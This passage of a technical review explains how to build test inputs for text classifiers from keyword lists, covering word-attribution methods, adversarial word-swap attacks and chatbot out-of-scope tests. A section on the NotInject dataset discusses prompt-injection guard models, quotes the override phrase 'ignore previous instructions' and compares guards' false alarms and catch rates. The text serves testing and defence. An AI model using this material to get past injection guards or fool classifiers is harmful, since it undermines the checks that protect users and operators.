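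They ran a small insertion test with other words. They wrote eight short sentences around words from their top-ten lists and added each sentence to every text with the opposite label. The accuracy of the classifier, a relative of BERT called DeBERTa, fell by 32% to 62%, compared with 0% to 8% when they replaced the keyword with a similar word or left it out. For example, changing "small" to "usual" in "It is just a small item" reduced the drop from 60% to 8%. The test shows that a class-level list can contain words that fool a classifier in texts that weren't used to build the list, but eight handwritten sentences can't show how well a typical word on the list would work.

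### Keywords that survive retraining

Some words reach the top of a list only by chance in training. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) filtered these out by retraining the classifier 100 times. The classifier sorted 38,760 web texts into eight types, such as news narratives, how-to pages and discussions.

In each run, they trained a classifier on a random two thirds of the texts and used integrated gradients to score the words in the rest. A word split into several tokens received the highest of its tokens' scores. They kept the top 20 words of each correctly classified text and averaged each word's scores by class. They then kept only the words that occurred in more than five texts and were selected in more than 60% of the runs.

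On average, 82 of a class's top 100 keywords were not in the top 100 of any other class. The method found no stable keywords for spoken texts, which the classifier identified poorly, with an average F1 score of 26%. Song lyrics and poems were even rarer but had an F1 score of 83% and still produced a full list, so lack of data doesn't fully explain the missing keywords for spoken texts.

Retraining does not remove accidental patterns in the data itself. The top keyword for opinion texts was "psalms", which passed the filter in 94% of runs, and "monday" passed in all of them. These words are useful to a tester, like "keith" in the newsgroup posts. A tester examining one deployed classifier has less reason to retrain, because a quirk of its training run is also a real weakness.

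### Cheaper ways to build a list

Scoring every word of every text is slow. The published anchor software took Mor and colleagues almost two days on 10,000 texts. They cut this to just over an hour by improving the code, then sped it up by as much as 30 times by accepting less precise scores and skipping stop words, rare words and words that could no longer reach the top of the list.

An older shortcut gives every word in the vocabulary one importance score without scoring individual texts. Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, trained a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights called filters along a text. To score each word, they multiplied the numbers in its vector by the filter weights and added up the absolute values of the products.

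The attack swapped two middle letters in each of a text's 10, 20 or 40 highest-scoring words, turning "boring" into "broing". The target networks treated any misspelt word as unknown, so the swap worked much like a deletion. The targets were a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a small transformer. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and assigning one of 20 tags to programming questions.

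The rival method, WordBug, scored the words of each text separately. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the single list did. On programming questions, accuracy was 4.6% lower on average with the single list than with WordBug. For 40,000 texts, choosing the words took 164 seconds with the list and 6,323 seconds with WordBug. However, Marzban and colleagues did not reproduce WordBug's original results on film reviews, so the comparison may be unfair to WordBug.

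Two limits matter more for test building. A list made from film reviews did worse than random words when applied to programming questions. Also, the score has no sign and isn't tied to a label, so a tester can't use it to determine which label a word favours.

### Choosing what to score with a bandit

*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) also looks for words that matter across a whole dataset, but it queries the target classifier and directs more of the queries to promising words. It does this with a multi-armed bandit, a procedure for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards.

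Each word in the dataset, apart from stop words, is an arm, and each arm has its own set of sentences that contain the word. The payoff is sensitivity, meaning how readily the label changes when something else replaces the word. The procedure works as follows:

1. Every word starts with a random estimate of its sensitivity, $G_w$.
2. The program draws a random number for each word, from a distribution that tends to give higher numbers to words with higher estimates, and picks the word with the highest draw. Promising words come up often, but others still get a chance.
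3. A language model replaces the chosen word in its sentences with words that fit the context, making ten attempts per sentence. The program discards any attempt that returns the original word.
4. The target classifier labels the new sentences. A sentence's local sensitivity reflects how often its label changed.
5. The program takes one sentence at random, with sensitivity $r_1$, and the most sensitive one, with $r_2$, and combines them as $L_w = 0.9\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2$. If the result is above zero, it becomes 1.
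6. The new result enters a running average, $G_w \leftarrow (N_w G_w + L_w)/(N_w + 1)$, where $N_w$ is the number of earlier picks.

Pandey and colleagues repeated this for 200,000 steps. The rounding in step 5 probably favours common words, because a word gets a result of 1 if the label changes in any of its sentences. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of producing a change. Each time a word is picked, it then has a 2% chance of getting a 1 if it has one sentence, and about a 64% chance if it has 50.

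A test of the method used about 35,000 airline tweets from CheckList, a toolkit that builds test sentences from templates. Some templates change a detail that shouldn't affect sentiment, such as a name. Most of the words changed this way had sensitivities below 0.2, including "Newark" at 0.04. Other templates add a phrase that should affect sentiment, and words from these had higher sensitivities, such as 0.62 for "exceptional" and 0.76 for "creepy". However, one meaningless user handle had a sensitivity of 0.93.

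On a test set of 1,800 tweets, 104 words had a sensitivity above 0.9, and replacing the word changed the label for about 83 of them. This test is lenient, because a word counted as a success if replacing it changed the label of any one sentence containing it.

Pandey and colleagues then used the list in an attack where a language model rewrites a film review to make itself misjudge the review's sentiment. They compared three general instructions, such as replacing up to two words with synonyms, with three that named the review's two most sensitive words. The table gives the best success rate for each kind of instruction.

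| Model under attack | General instructions | Instructions naming sensitive words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.7% | 37.2% |

Only GPT-3.5 shows a large gain, and its best result used sensitivities measured on Qwen. With sensitivities measured on GPT-3.5 itself, it reached 46.1%. The instructions also differed in more than the words they named, and no version named two random words, so the list may not be the only cause of the gain.

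Some successes may not be classifier errors. One rewrite turned "a charming and often affecting journey" into "a charming but sometimes disconcerting journey", which is a less favourable review. In a separate experiment, Pandey and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model with a reward based on the sensitivities of words in single sentences. The best success rate rose from 31% to 93%, but human raters accepted only 26% of the paraphrases sampled from the version that reached 93% as genuine adversarial examples.

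SMAB also produces a single list for all labels, which is a drawback when building inputs from keywords. A high score means that replacing the word can change the label, but not that adding it will push a text towards `balance`. Running the bandit separately on each label's texts would give one list per label, but the scores would still measure only the effect of replacing a word.

### A dictionary for repeated attacks

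Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, store replacements instead of single words. They took the 200 most frequent words in a film-review dataset, leaving out stop words and names, and picked 100 reviews containing each. A modified version of TextFooler attacked these reviews, and they recorded the replacements that helped to change the label. Each replacement of $w$ by $w'$ then received the score

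$$C + L + F - S.$$

$C$ is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and $L$ is the LIME score adapted to replacements. $F$ is the share of attempts in which the replacement changed the label, and $S$ measures how much the replacement changed the meaning. A further adjustment raises the score when later attacks succeed and lowers it when they fail.

Positive and negative reviews needed separate dictionaries because only about 5% of the replacements that worked in one direction also worked in reverse. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive review negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" doesn't reliably make it label a negative review positive.

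To attack a new review, the program runs the classifier on it and picks the dictionary for the predicted label. It finds the parts of the review with high-scoring words and applies the best replacements, up to 30, until the label changes. It then undoes any unnecessary replacements.

The next table shows results on 1,000 reviews with BERT as the target. E2A is an earlier attack that learns which words matter from a separate set of texts but doesn't rank the replacements.

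| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 106.7 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 39.3 |
| Dictionary from the target itself | 98.5% | 29.1 |
| Same, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.7% | 27.5 |
| Dictionary from a similar model | 97.7% | 31.2 |
| Same, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.3% | 30.0 |

The altered reviews mostly kept their meaning. Five English teachers each judged 100 of them and assigned the original label to an average of 95.6. However, they often described the wording as clunky or unnatural.

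The dictionary needs about 30% fewer queries than E2A and about a quarter as many as TextFooler, but these figures leave out the work of building it. Enhos and colleagues estimate that building a full dictionary would require scoring about 250,000 word pairs and take under an hour on one graphics processor. If each pair took only one query, the dictionary would save queries over TextFooler only after about 3,200 reviews. A tester with 50 questions to write would be better off scoring words directly, unless a suitable list already existed.

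How well a borrowed list works also depends on how closely the two models match. Enhos and colleagues attacked a convolutional network using a dictionary built from BERT and still succeeded 96.8% of the time. They also used the dictionaries for defence, reversing suspicious replacements before classifying a review. With BERT's dictionary, the defended network classified only 62% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 90% with its own. A poor entry does less harm in the attack, which checks the target's answer and tries another entry, than in the defence, which acts on the list without such a check. A tester should therefore treat a borrowed list as a set of candidates to try on the target classifier.

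### Words that matter only in some sentences

Even a list built from the target classifier averages over contexts. In the invented table, "much" has a mean of only 0.08. That could come from a score of 0.4 in six questions like "How much do I have left?" and zero in the other 24, where "balance" or another word already determines the label. The list makes "much" look weak, although it would be a good choice for questions like those six. A word with a high average can also have no effect in a sentence that contains stronger evidence for another label.

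One remedy is to make separate lists for different kinds of sentence. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* for a classifier that detects customer messages written by a language model. They grouped parts of messages by dialogue act (what the customer is doing, such as stating a preferred area for a hotel) and ranked the words within each group. Removing words from a message affected the prediction more when the words came from the lists for its dialogue acts than when they came from a single list for the whole dataset. This held for both datasets, both classes and both ranking methods they tried.

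A chatbot tester could similarly separate "how much" questions from "what is" questions within one intent, but the amount of data limits this. If an intent has 100 training questions split into five equal groups, each group has only 20, and a minimum count of five would remove any word that occurs in less than a quarter of a group's questions.

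## How are the chosen words combined into a test input?

To make a test input, the tester must put the keywords into a text whose correct label is known. The tester can add them to an existing text, replace some of its words with them, or write a new text around them.

### Adding, replacing and writing afresh

For the invented bank's chatbot, the question "How do I find my lost card?" has the intent `lost_card`, whose keywords are "lost" and "card". The keywords for the `balance` intent are "balance" and "account".

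*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses the first two constructions, which it calls keyword addition and keyword replacement. In keyword addition, the tester keeps the original question and adds keywords from another label: "How do I find my lost card? There's a large balance in that account." The customer still wants to find the card, so the correct label is still `lost_card`, and a switch to `balance` is an error. The test fails if the added words introduce a second request, as in "How do I find my lost card and my account balance?" A classifier that can give only one label isn't clearly wrong to choose `balance` for that question.

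In replacement, the tester swaps the question's keywords for the other label's. Replacing "lost card" with "account balance" gives "How do I find my account balance?", which is a valid `balance` question, so a classifier that changes its answer to `balance` is right. Swapping only "card" gives "How do I find my lost balance?", which could come from a customer whose money has disappeared, and two people might well label it differently.

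When writing a new text, the tester keeps only the keywords. "Has anyone ever lost a card game on purpose?" contains "lost" and "card" but is out of scope for a bank, so predicting `lost_card` is an error. The new text can accidentally express the original intent, as "I lost the card you sent me last week" does. "I lost my library card" doesn't, but a hurried labeller might label it `lost_card`.

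Replacement is the riskiest of the three methods because it removes the words that made the old label correct and adds words that may make another label correct. Good keywords increase this risk, since the words that best identify an intent are often the ones that express it. Addition is safer because it leaves the original request in place, and a writer who starts from scratch can decide on the meaning first.

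### When a swap changes the right answer

In *Towards Responsible AI for Financial Transactions*, Maree, Modal and Omlin (2022) tested a Norwegian bank's payment classifier, which sorts transactions into categories such as groceries and transportation with 98.2% accuracy. They listed words unique to each category, then replaced words from one list with words from another. The predicted category changed for about 80% of transactions with one word replaced, and for about 90% with more than one.

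Maree and colleagues concluded that the classifier was vulnerable to changes in the text, but a swap can also change the correct category. If a wine shop's name replaces a kindergarten's in a payment's text, the text then describes a purchase of alcohol, and the classifier should change its answer. The researchers did not report checking the correct category after each swap, so the 80% includes both errors and correct answers in unknown proportions.

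A language model can introduce the same problem. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* used GPT-4o to write its test inputs, and the instructions for replacement asked for a text "classified into the new target class". If GPT-4o does this well, the new label is correct, so a classifier that keeps the old label is wrong. The paper describes no check of which label is correct.

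An edit can also leave the label unchanged when the tester wanted to change it. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) used GPT-4 to negate "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta", but GPT-4 wrote "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which has the same intent. The remedy was to write a few negated versions of each intent by hand and have GPT-4 rewrite the question to match one of them. It should also help to decide what a new text is supposed to mean before asking a model to write it from keywords.

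### OutFlip: replacing words by gradient

*OutFlip* (2021) aims to change the meaning of the text. It uses gradients to replace words in a chatbot's training questions, turning them into out-of-scope texts. Computing the gradients requires access to the classifier's internals.

Gradients save a great deal of work here. Let $e$ be the vector that represents the old word, $e'$ the vector for a candidate, and $g$ the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the old word's vector. The swap changes the loss by approximately

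$$(e' - e) \cdot g.$$

Once $g$ is known, scoring each candidate takes only a multiplication, so a program can rank the whole vocabulary without running the classifier on every version of the text. If the loss is measured against the original intent, a tester would look for a word that changes the meaning but keeps the loss low, because the classifier then still assigns the old intent. The approximation is most accurate for small changes, and replacing a word can be a large change, so it makes sense to run the classifier on the few best candidates.

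A word swap meant to produce an out-of-scope text can fail by creating a different in-scope intent or by leaving the original intent unchanged. In a chatbot for air travel, replacing "fare" with "airplane" could turn a question about prices into one about aircraft, which may be another intent the chatbot handles. Replacing "Denver" with another city would leave the intent unchanged, because the city does not determine what kind of information the traveller wants.

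The formula also doesn't account for grammar, so the highest-ranked word may leave the question garbled. A garbled question belongs to no intent, which makes the out-of-scope label easier to get, but customers are unlikely to type one.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a label has $n$ keywords, each text uses $m$ of them, the tester wants $t$ texts per combination, and there are $L$ labels. The number of texts is

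$$\binom{n}{m} \times t \times L, \qquad \text{where } \binom{n}{m} = \frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}.$$

The next table gives the totals for three texts per combination.

| Keywords per label | Keywords per text | Combinations per label | Texts for 3 labels | Texts for 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 45 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 405 | 20,250 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 | 1,080 | 54,000 |

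A language model can easily write 54,000 short questions, but a person checking them at 20 seconds each would need 300 hours. Checking 4,500 texts at that rate would take 25 hours. Larson and colleagues also found that checking out-of-scope questions required expert knowledge of all the intents, because a question that doesn't match one intent may match another.

Addition and replacement multiply the total again, because each label's texts can receive keywords from every other label. With 150 labels, this gives 150 × 149 = 22,350 pairings. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reduced these to 450 by drawing three other labels at random for each of the 150 intents in CLINC150.

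Sampling loses less than these totals suggest, because the combinations overlap. Each keyword appears in a fraction $m/n$ of them. With five keywords taken in pairs, "balance" is in four of the ten. If "balance" fools the classifier whatever the other word is, all four pairs produce errors, but the tester has found only one weakness. Five pairs, chosen so that each keyword appears twice, would probably reveal nearly as much as all ten. For the same reason, a tester should count errors per keyword as well as per text.

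### How many keywords belong in one text?

Adding more keywords usually has a larger effect on the classifier's prediction. Suppose a simple classifier adds up word weights, each keyword adds 1.5 to the score for `balance`, and the scores for all three intents are otherwise zero. Softmax then gives `balance` a probability of 0.33 with no keywords, 0.69 with one, 0.91 with two and 0.98 with three, so most of the gain comes from the first two.

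Meanwhile, each added keyword makes it harder to write a plausible question that is out of scope. "Balance" alone fits a question about gymnastics. With "balance" and "account", the writer can still ask how scientists account for a cat's sense of balance. Adding "available" leads to something like "Is any written account available of how tightrope walkers keep their balance?", which is out of scope but which a bank customer is unlikely to type. The keywords for an intent tend to belong to the same kind of request, so a text that contains several of them will usually be that request unless the writer strains to avoid it. The 2024 study of chatbot questions settled on pairs of keywords.

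### NotInject: harmless prompts with suspicious words

The NotInject dataset varies the number of keywords. It tests guard models, which are text classifiers that screen messages to a language model for prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions). A typical attack begins "ignore previous instructions", so a guard may learn to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack. The guard ProtectAIv2 flagged a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

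Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject by writing afresh. They chose the words by counting. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, with rank 1 for the most frequent, and scored each word by

$$\Delta r(w) = R_{\text{harmless}}(w) - R_{\text{attack}}(w).$$

If "ignore" were 3,000th among harmless prompts and 100th among attacks, it would score 2,900. The measure favours rare words. A word that moves from 20,000th to 10,000th scores 10,000, while one that moves from 1,000th to first scores only 999, even though its frequency changes far more.

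Two filters then cleaned up the list. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each word was especially frequent in malicious prompts, and three people with security expertise rated the remaining words from 1 to 5. Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average above 3. The filtering removes irrelevant words, but can also remove accidental keywords like "keith" in the newsgroup posts. NotInject therefore tests guards on words that people find suspicious, and could miss other weak spots.

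GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless texts with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three. A language model checked them for hidden attacks, and people then reviewed them. The three-word texts are a small sample of the 234,136 triples that 113 words can form.

The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each guard accepted and the percentage of attacks it caught. The ordinary harmless prompts and the attacks come from other datasets. GPT-4o is a general language model that Li and Liu instructed to act as a guard, and InjecGuard is their own guard.

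| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | One suspicious word | Two | Three | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.2% | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.9% | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 85.7% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 81.4% | 77.4% |

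Li and Liu described ProtectAIv2's overall accuracy on NotInject, 56.6%, as close to random guessing. That comparison is strange because every text in the dataset is harmless, so a guard that never raised an alarm would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 came close to that score, but it missed most of the attacks. PromptGuard did very poorly on NotInject, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless prompts, so the suspicious words explain only part of its errors. ProtectAIv2 is the clearest case of keywords causing false alarms, since its accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on NotInject than on ordinary harmless prompts.

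Every guard in the table did worse with three words than with one, but the topics also changed. Everyday questions make up 58 of the one-word texts but only 19 of the three-word texts, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. A technical question may look more like an attack whatever words it contains, so the change in topics could explain some of the drop. The topics may have changed because of the writing problem in the bank example, since it is presumably easier to fit three hacking words into a question about programming than into one about dinner.

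Newer guards raise far fewer false alarms on the same texts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several models that screen for unsafe content more broadly. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the one-word texts and 10.6% of the three-word texts. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. Each group has 113 texts, so 3.5% is four texts, and differences between the better guards are hard to interpret.

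### Bare word lists and fluent sentences

A tester can submit the keywords alone, as in "balance account". This is quick, and a program can run thousands of combinations. It shows whether the words are enough to produce the label with no other text to support or contradict them.

But it is hard to call the answer an error. Someone who types "balance account" into a bank's chatbot probably does want a balance, so `balance` is a sensible guess. A confident answer to a word like "keith" is plainly unjustified, but few people would send that word by itself. Neither input gives the classifier any context to use. In the river-bank question, a reader can tell from the other words that the topic is physical balance, so a fluent sentence tests whether the classifier uses those words. Since users mostly send sentences, errors on sentences are a better guide to the errors users will see.

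*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* tested how RoBERTa, trained on only five examples per intent, responds to keywords alone. Cutting each text down to the words that explained the prediction lowered confidence by about 35% on HWU64 and 31% on CLINC150. Removing those words and keeping the rest lowered it by about 65% on both. Confidence therefore depended mostly on the keywords, but a good part of it also depended on the other words, so a bare list of keywords can understate their effect in a sentence.

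Words tested on their own are still useful for screening. After training a first version of their guard, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so they considered a token biased if the guard flagged it as one. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts around random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and Li and Liu added the texts to the training data and retrained the guard. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%.

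This suggests that errors on single tokens point to errors on sentences. A comparison with texts built around random tokens would have made the evidence stronger, since those texts might have helped almost as much. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and NotInject from the same instructions, so the guard may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. Increasing the number of extra texts to 2,000 raised accuracy on NotInject to 92.6%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 77.4% to 71.1%.

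It makes sense to test each word alone first and write sentences only around those the classifier labels confidently. If the classifier then labels the sentence correctly, the context has outweighed the keyword. A tester with time should also write sentences around a few words that failed this screening, since some words affect the prediction only alongside others, like "much" in "How much do I have left?"

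### NaturalAdversaries: fluent text at a cost

In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to generate a text from its most influential words and its label. They used texts that the target classifier had labelled correctly, scored the words of each with LIME or integrated gradients, and kept the top 20%. To make a test input, they gave GPT-2 the top words from a text together with the opposite label. For example, given the top words from a hateful message, GPT-2 was meant to generate a harmless message that used them.

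They tried this on classifiers for hate speech and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared it with TextFooler and with HotFlip, an earlier method that replaces words using gradients. Crowd workers chose the correct label for 150 texts per method and judged how natural each text seemed. The table gives the share of texts that seemed natural and the share that fooled the target classifier or a second classifier that the method had not used.

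| Method | Hate speech: natural | Fooled target | Fooled second | Sentence pairs: natural | Fooled target | Fooled second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% | 64% | 33% | 38% |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 73% | 21% | 36% | 89% | 27% | 42% |

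GPT-2's texts were more natural than TextFooler's and usually fooled the target less often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because TextFooler keeps changing a text until the classifier makes a mistake, while GPT-2 generates text without access to the classifier's predictions. Against the second classifier, TextFooler's lead on sentence pairs shrank to a few percentage points. Texts that fool the target 21% to 31% of the time without any such search are reasonably useful to a tester, particularly if they resemble what people write.

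Some of the errors are open to dispute. A hate-speech text counted as toxic if even one of its three judges thought so, and agreement between judges was only moderate. In one text that counted as toxic, the writer was glad about a vaccine's popularity but wondered "if this would be a good thing for our democracy". The classifier labeled this text harmless, and many readers would too. Requiring at least two of the three judges to call a text toxic would make the labels more reliable.

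Gabriel and colleagues also caution that blaming a single keyword for a decision may be too simple. They did not give GPT-2 randomly chosen words for comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of the keywords from that of the new sentences themselves. GPT-2's sentences may differ from the tweets used to train the classifier, whichever words they contain.

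## What happened when pairs of frequent words were used to test chatbots?

The question about balancing on a river bank shows a problem that Li and colleagues measured across all five intent datasets. Between June and August 2023, they had ChatGPT write 11,080 questions using pairs of frequent words, and kept 3,732 after checking the labels. BERT's confidence was worse at separating these questions from in-scope ones than at separating ordinary out-of-scope questions from in-scope ones. The difference was large on Banking77 and almost zero on HWU64.

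### Five words, ten pairs, forty questions

Li and colleagues used the basic counting recipe to find the five most frequent words for each intent. They also tried choosing words by an SVM's weights, but this gave too few words for many intents. Five words form ten pairs, and ChatGPT wrote four questions per pair, so each intent should have 40 questions.

The researchers chose pairs by trial but gave no figures. Questions written around a single keyword resembled the in-scope questions less. With three or more keywords, ChatGPT often failed to use them all or to write an out-of-scope question.

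For the CLINC150 intent `translate`, one pair was "hello" and "say". The program gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) the intent's name and five in-scope examples, then asked for a question of fewer than 15 tokens that contained both words but was unrelated to the intent. One result was "Should I say hello to my neighbors every morning". ChatGPT tended to reuse the same words when asked for several questions at once, so the program requested them one at a time and showed it the earlier ones to prevent duplicates.

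Each question then went through a label check in three stages:

1. ChatGPT judged whether the question was related to the intent that had supplied its keywords.
2. ChatGPT received the names of all the dataset's intents and judged whether the question was related to any of them.
3. The researchers read the questions that were left. They compared unclear ones with in-scope examples and discarded any they couldn't agree on.

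"How to say the spanish word for hello" did not survive the automatic stages, because it is a request for a translation.

Writing the questions with GPT-3.5-turbo cost very little. Li and colleagues note that crowd workers on an earlier project earned $0.20 for three paraphrases. At that rate, 11,080 questions would cost about $740. GPT-3.5-turbo cost $0.0015 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.003 per 1,000 output tokens, so even with 1,000 input tokens per question, the whole set would cost about $17 to write. The automatic checks would add to that, and the researchers' reading time was probably the largest expense.

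### How many questions survived

| Dataset | Written | Left after first check | Left after second check | Kept after reading | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6,000 | 4,442 | 2,278 | 2,266 | 38% |
| Banking77 | 1,440 | 1,169 | 742 | 734 | 51% |
| ATIS | 640 | 458 | 226 | 220 | 34% |
| Snips | 280 | 200 | 95 | 90 | 32% |
| HWU64 | 2,720 | 1,903 | 438 | 422 | 16% |
| All | 11,080 | 8,172 | 3,779 | 3,732 | 34% |

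With 10 word pairs per intent and 4 questions per pair, each intent should have 40 questions. The totals for CLINC150 (6,000 questions for 150 intents) and Snips (280 for seven) match this. Banking77's 77 intents should have produced 3,080 questions, but the table lists only 1,440. Li and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. If every intent they used received its full 40 questions, the Banking77 results cover only 36 of the 77 intents, and readers can't tell which ones.

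HWU64's total is slightly off in the other direction. It would fit 68 intents, but the dataset has 64, and the study left two of those out of training and testing. These two, `General_Quirky` and `QA_Factoid`, cover such a wide range of questions that little would have counted as out of scope. It is unclear from the paper whether their names were still on the list given to ChatGPT in the second check. If they were, that would help explain why this check removed 77% of the remaining HWU64 questions.

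The researchers read 3,779 questions and found that only 47 (1.2%) were in scope, so the labels in the final set are probably reliable. They don't report reading the 7,301 questions that ChatGPT had discarded. They considered wrongly discarded questions unimportant because they only needed enough good ones. But BERT may also misclassify questions that ChatGPT mistakenly links to an intent, so discarding them could have removed some of the hardest test inputs.

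### What the questions look like

| Question | Keywords | Dataset and intent |
|---|---|---|
| "how do i find and locate a lost pet" | "find", "locate" | CLINC150, `find_phone` |
| "are french and english official languages in canada" | "french", "english" | CLINC150, `change_language` |
| "what are age-appropriate money lessons for children" | "age", "children" | Banking77, `age_limit` |
| "do you know any foreign exchange officers nearby" | "foreign", "know" | Banking77, `exchange_rate` |
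| "how do i make a homemade washing machine" | "make", "machine" | HWU64, `iot_coffee` |
| "what time does the golden gate bridge open" | "time", "open" | ATIS, `flight_time` |
| "can i book a reservation for the flight" | "book", "reservation" | Snips, `BookRestaurant` |
| "what's the vibe like going there" | "like", "going" | Snips, `GetWeather` |

Most of these are questions that someone might type, and a reader can easily tell a lost pet from a lost phone. The question about "foreign exchange officers" is less clear, because "officers" may be a slip for "offices". In that case, the customer wants to change money, and a bank might reasonably want its bot to help.

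The flight question is out of scope only because Snips has no intent for booking flights. A tester who reuses these questions on another chatbot would have to recheck every label.

Counting word frequency alone can select keywords that aren't specific to one topic. "Like" and "going" are frequent in weather questions, but also in questions about most other subjects. If a classifier confidently assigns "what's the vibe like going there" to `GetWeather`, those two words may not be the reason.

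### Two ways to measure the overlap in confidence

Li and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller, faster version of BERT) on in-scope questions only. They compared each model's confidence on in-scope test questions with its confidence on two sets of out-of-scope questions, the keyword-built set and one they call general. The general set consisted of the 1,000 out-of-scope test questions that Larson and colleagues released with CLINC150, minus any that matched an intent in one of the other four datasets.

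Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-scope question gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

A classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 if its confidence carries no information and 1 if it separates in-scope from out-of-scope questions perfectly. Suppose three in-scope questions get confidences of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.80, while the river-bank question gets 0.94 and the weather question 0.24. The in-scope question has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, all except 0.80 against 0.94, so the AUROC is 0.83.

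AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working chatbot needs one. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of out-of-scope questions that get through when the threshold is set to let through 95% of in-scope questions. In the small example, the threshold has to be 0.80 to let through all three in-scope questions. The river-bank question then gets through and the weather question doesn't, so the rate is 50%.

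### BERT's results

| Dataset | AUROC, general | AUROC, keyword-built | False positive rate, general | False positive rate, keyword-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.968 | 0.914 | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| Banking77 | 0.964 | 0.810 | 20.5% | 63.9% |
| ATIS | 0.964 | 0.953 | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| Snips | 0.956 | 0.864 | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| HWU64 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 39.2% | 46.2% |

On Banking77, a threshold that accepts 95% of real banking questions also accepts nearly two thirds of the questions built from keywords, compared with a fifth of the general questions. The pattern is the same but weaker on CLINC150 and Snips.

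The differences on ATIS and HWU64 are small enough that chance could account for much of them. The false positive rates differ by about 7 percentage points on each dataset. With 220 and 422 keyword-built questions, respectively, the margin of error would be about 6 points for each difference if the questions were independent, but many share a keyword, so the true margin is wider. On HWU64, BERT was also often confident about the general questions, which left less room for the keyword-built ones to produce a higher false positive rate.

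The paper's third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is again better, depends on how many out-of-scope questions there are. A classifier with random confidence would score about 0.89 if 700 in-scope questions were mixed with 90 out-of-scope ones, but about 0.41 if they were mixed with 1,000. For Snips, the score rises from 0.982 on general questions to 0.993 on keyword-built ones, and it also rises for ATIS and HWU64. This seems to contradict the other two measures, but those three datasets have far fewer keyword-built questions than general ones, so the rise can't be used to judge which kind is harder.

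Softmax confidence is a fragile score. *DROID* (2025), which proposes another way of detecting out-of-scope questions, calls it brittle and sensitive to calibration. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an energy score, which in its usual form is based on

$$\ln \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score of label $j$. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 2.41. Adding 3 to each raises this to 5.41 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the energy score keeps information about the overall size of the scores that softmax throws away. The keyword-built questions were still closer to the in-scope ones on Banking77 and CLINC150, for all three models. The overlap is therefore not just a side effect of forcing the probabilities to add up to one.

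### Did the keywords cause the drop?

Li and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the keywords, but their comparison can't establish this because the two out-of-scope sets also differ in other ways. Crowd workers wrote the general questions and ChatGPT wrote the others. ChatGPT also had a length limit and was shown five in-scope examples first, so it may have copied their phrasing or stayed close to their subject.

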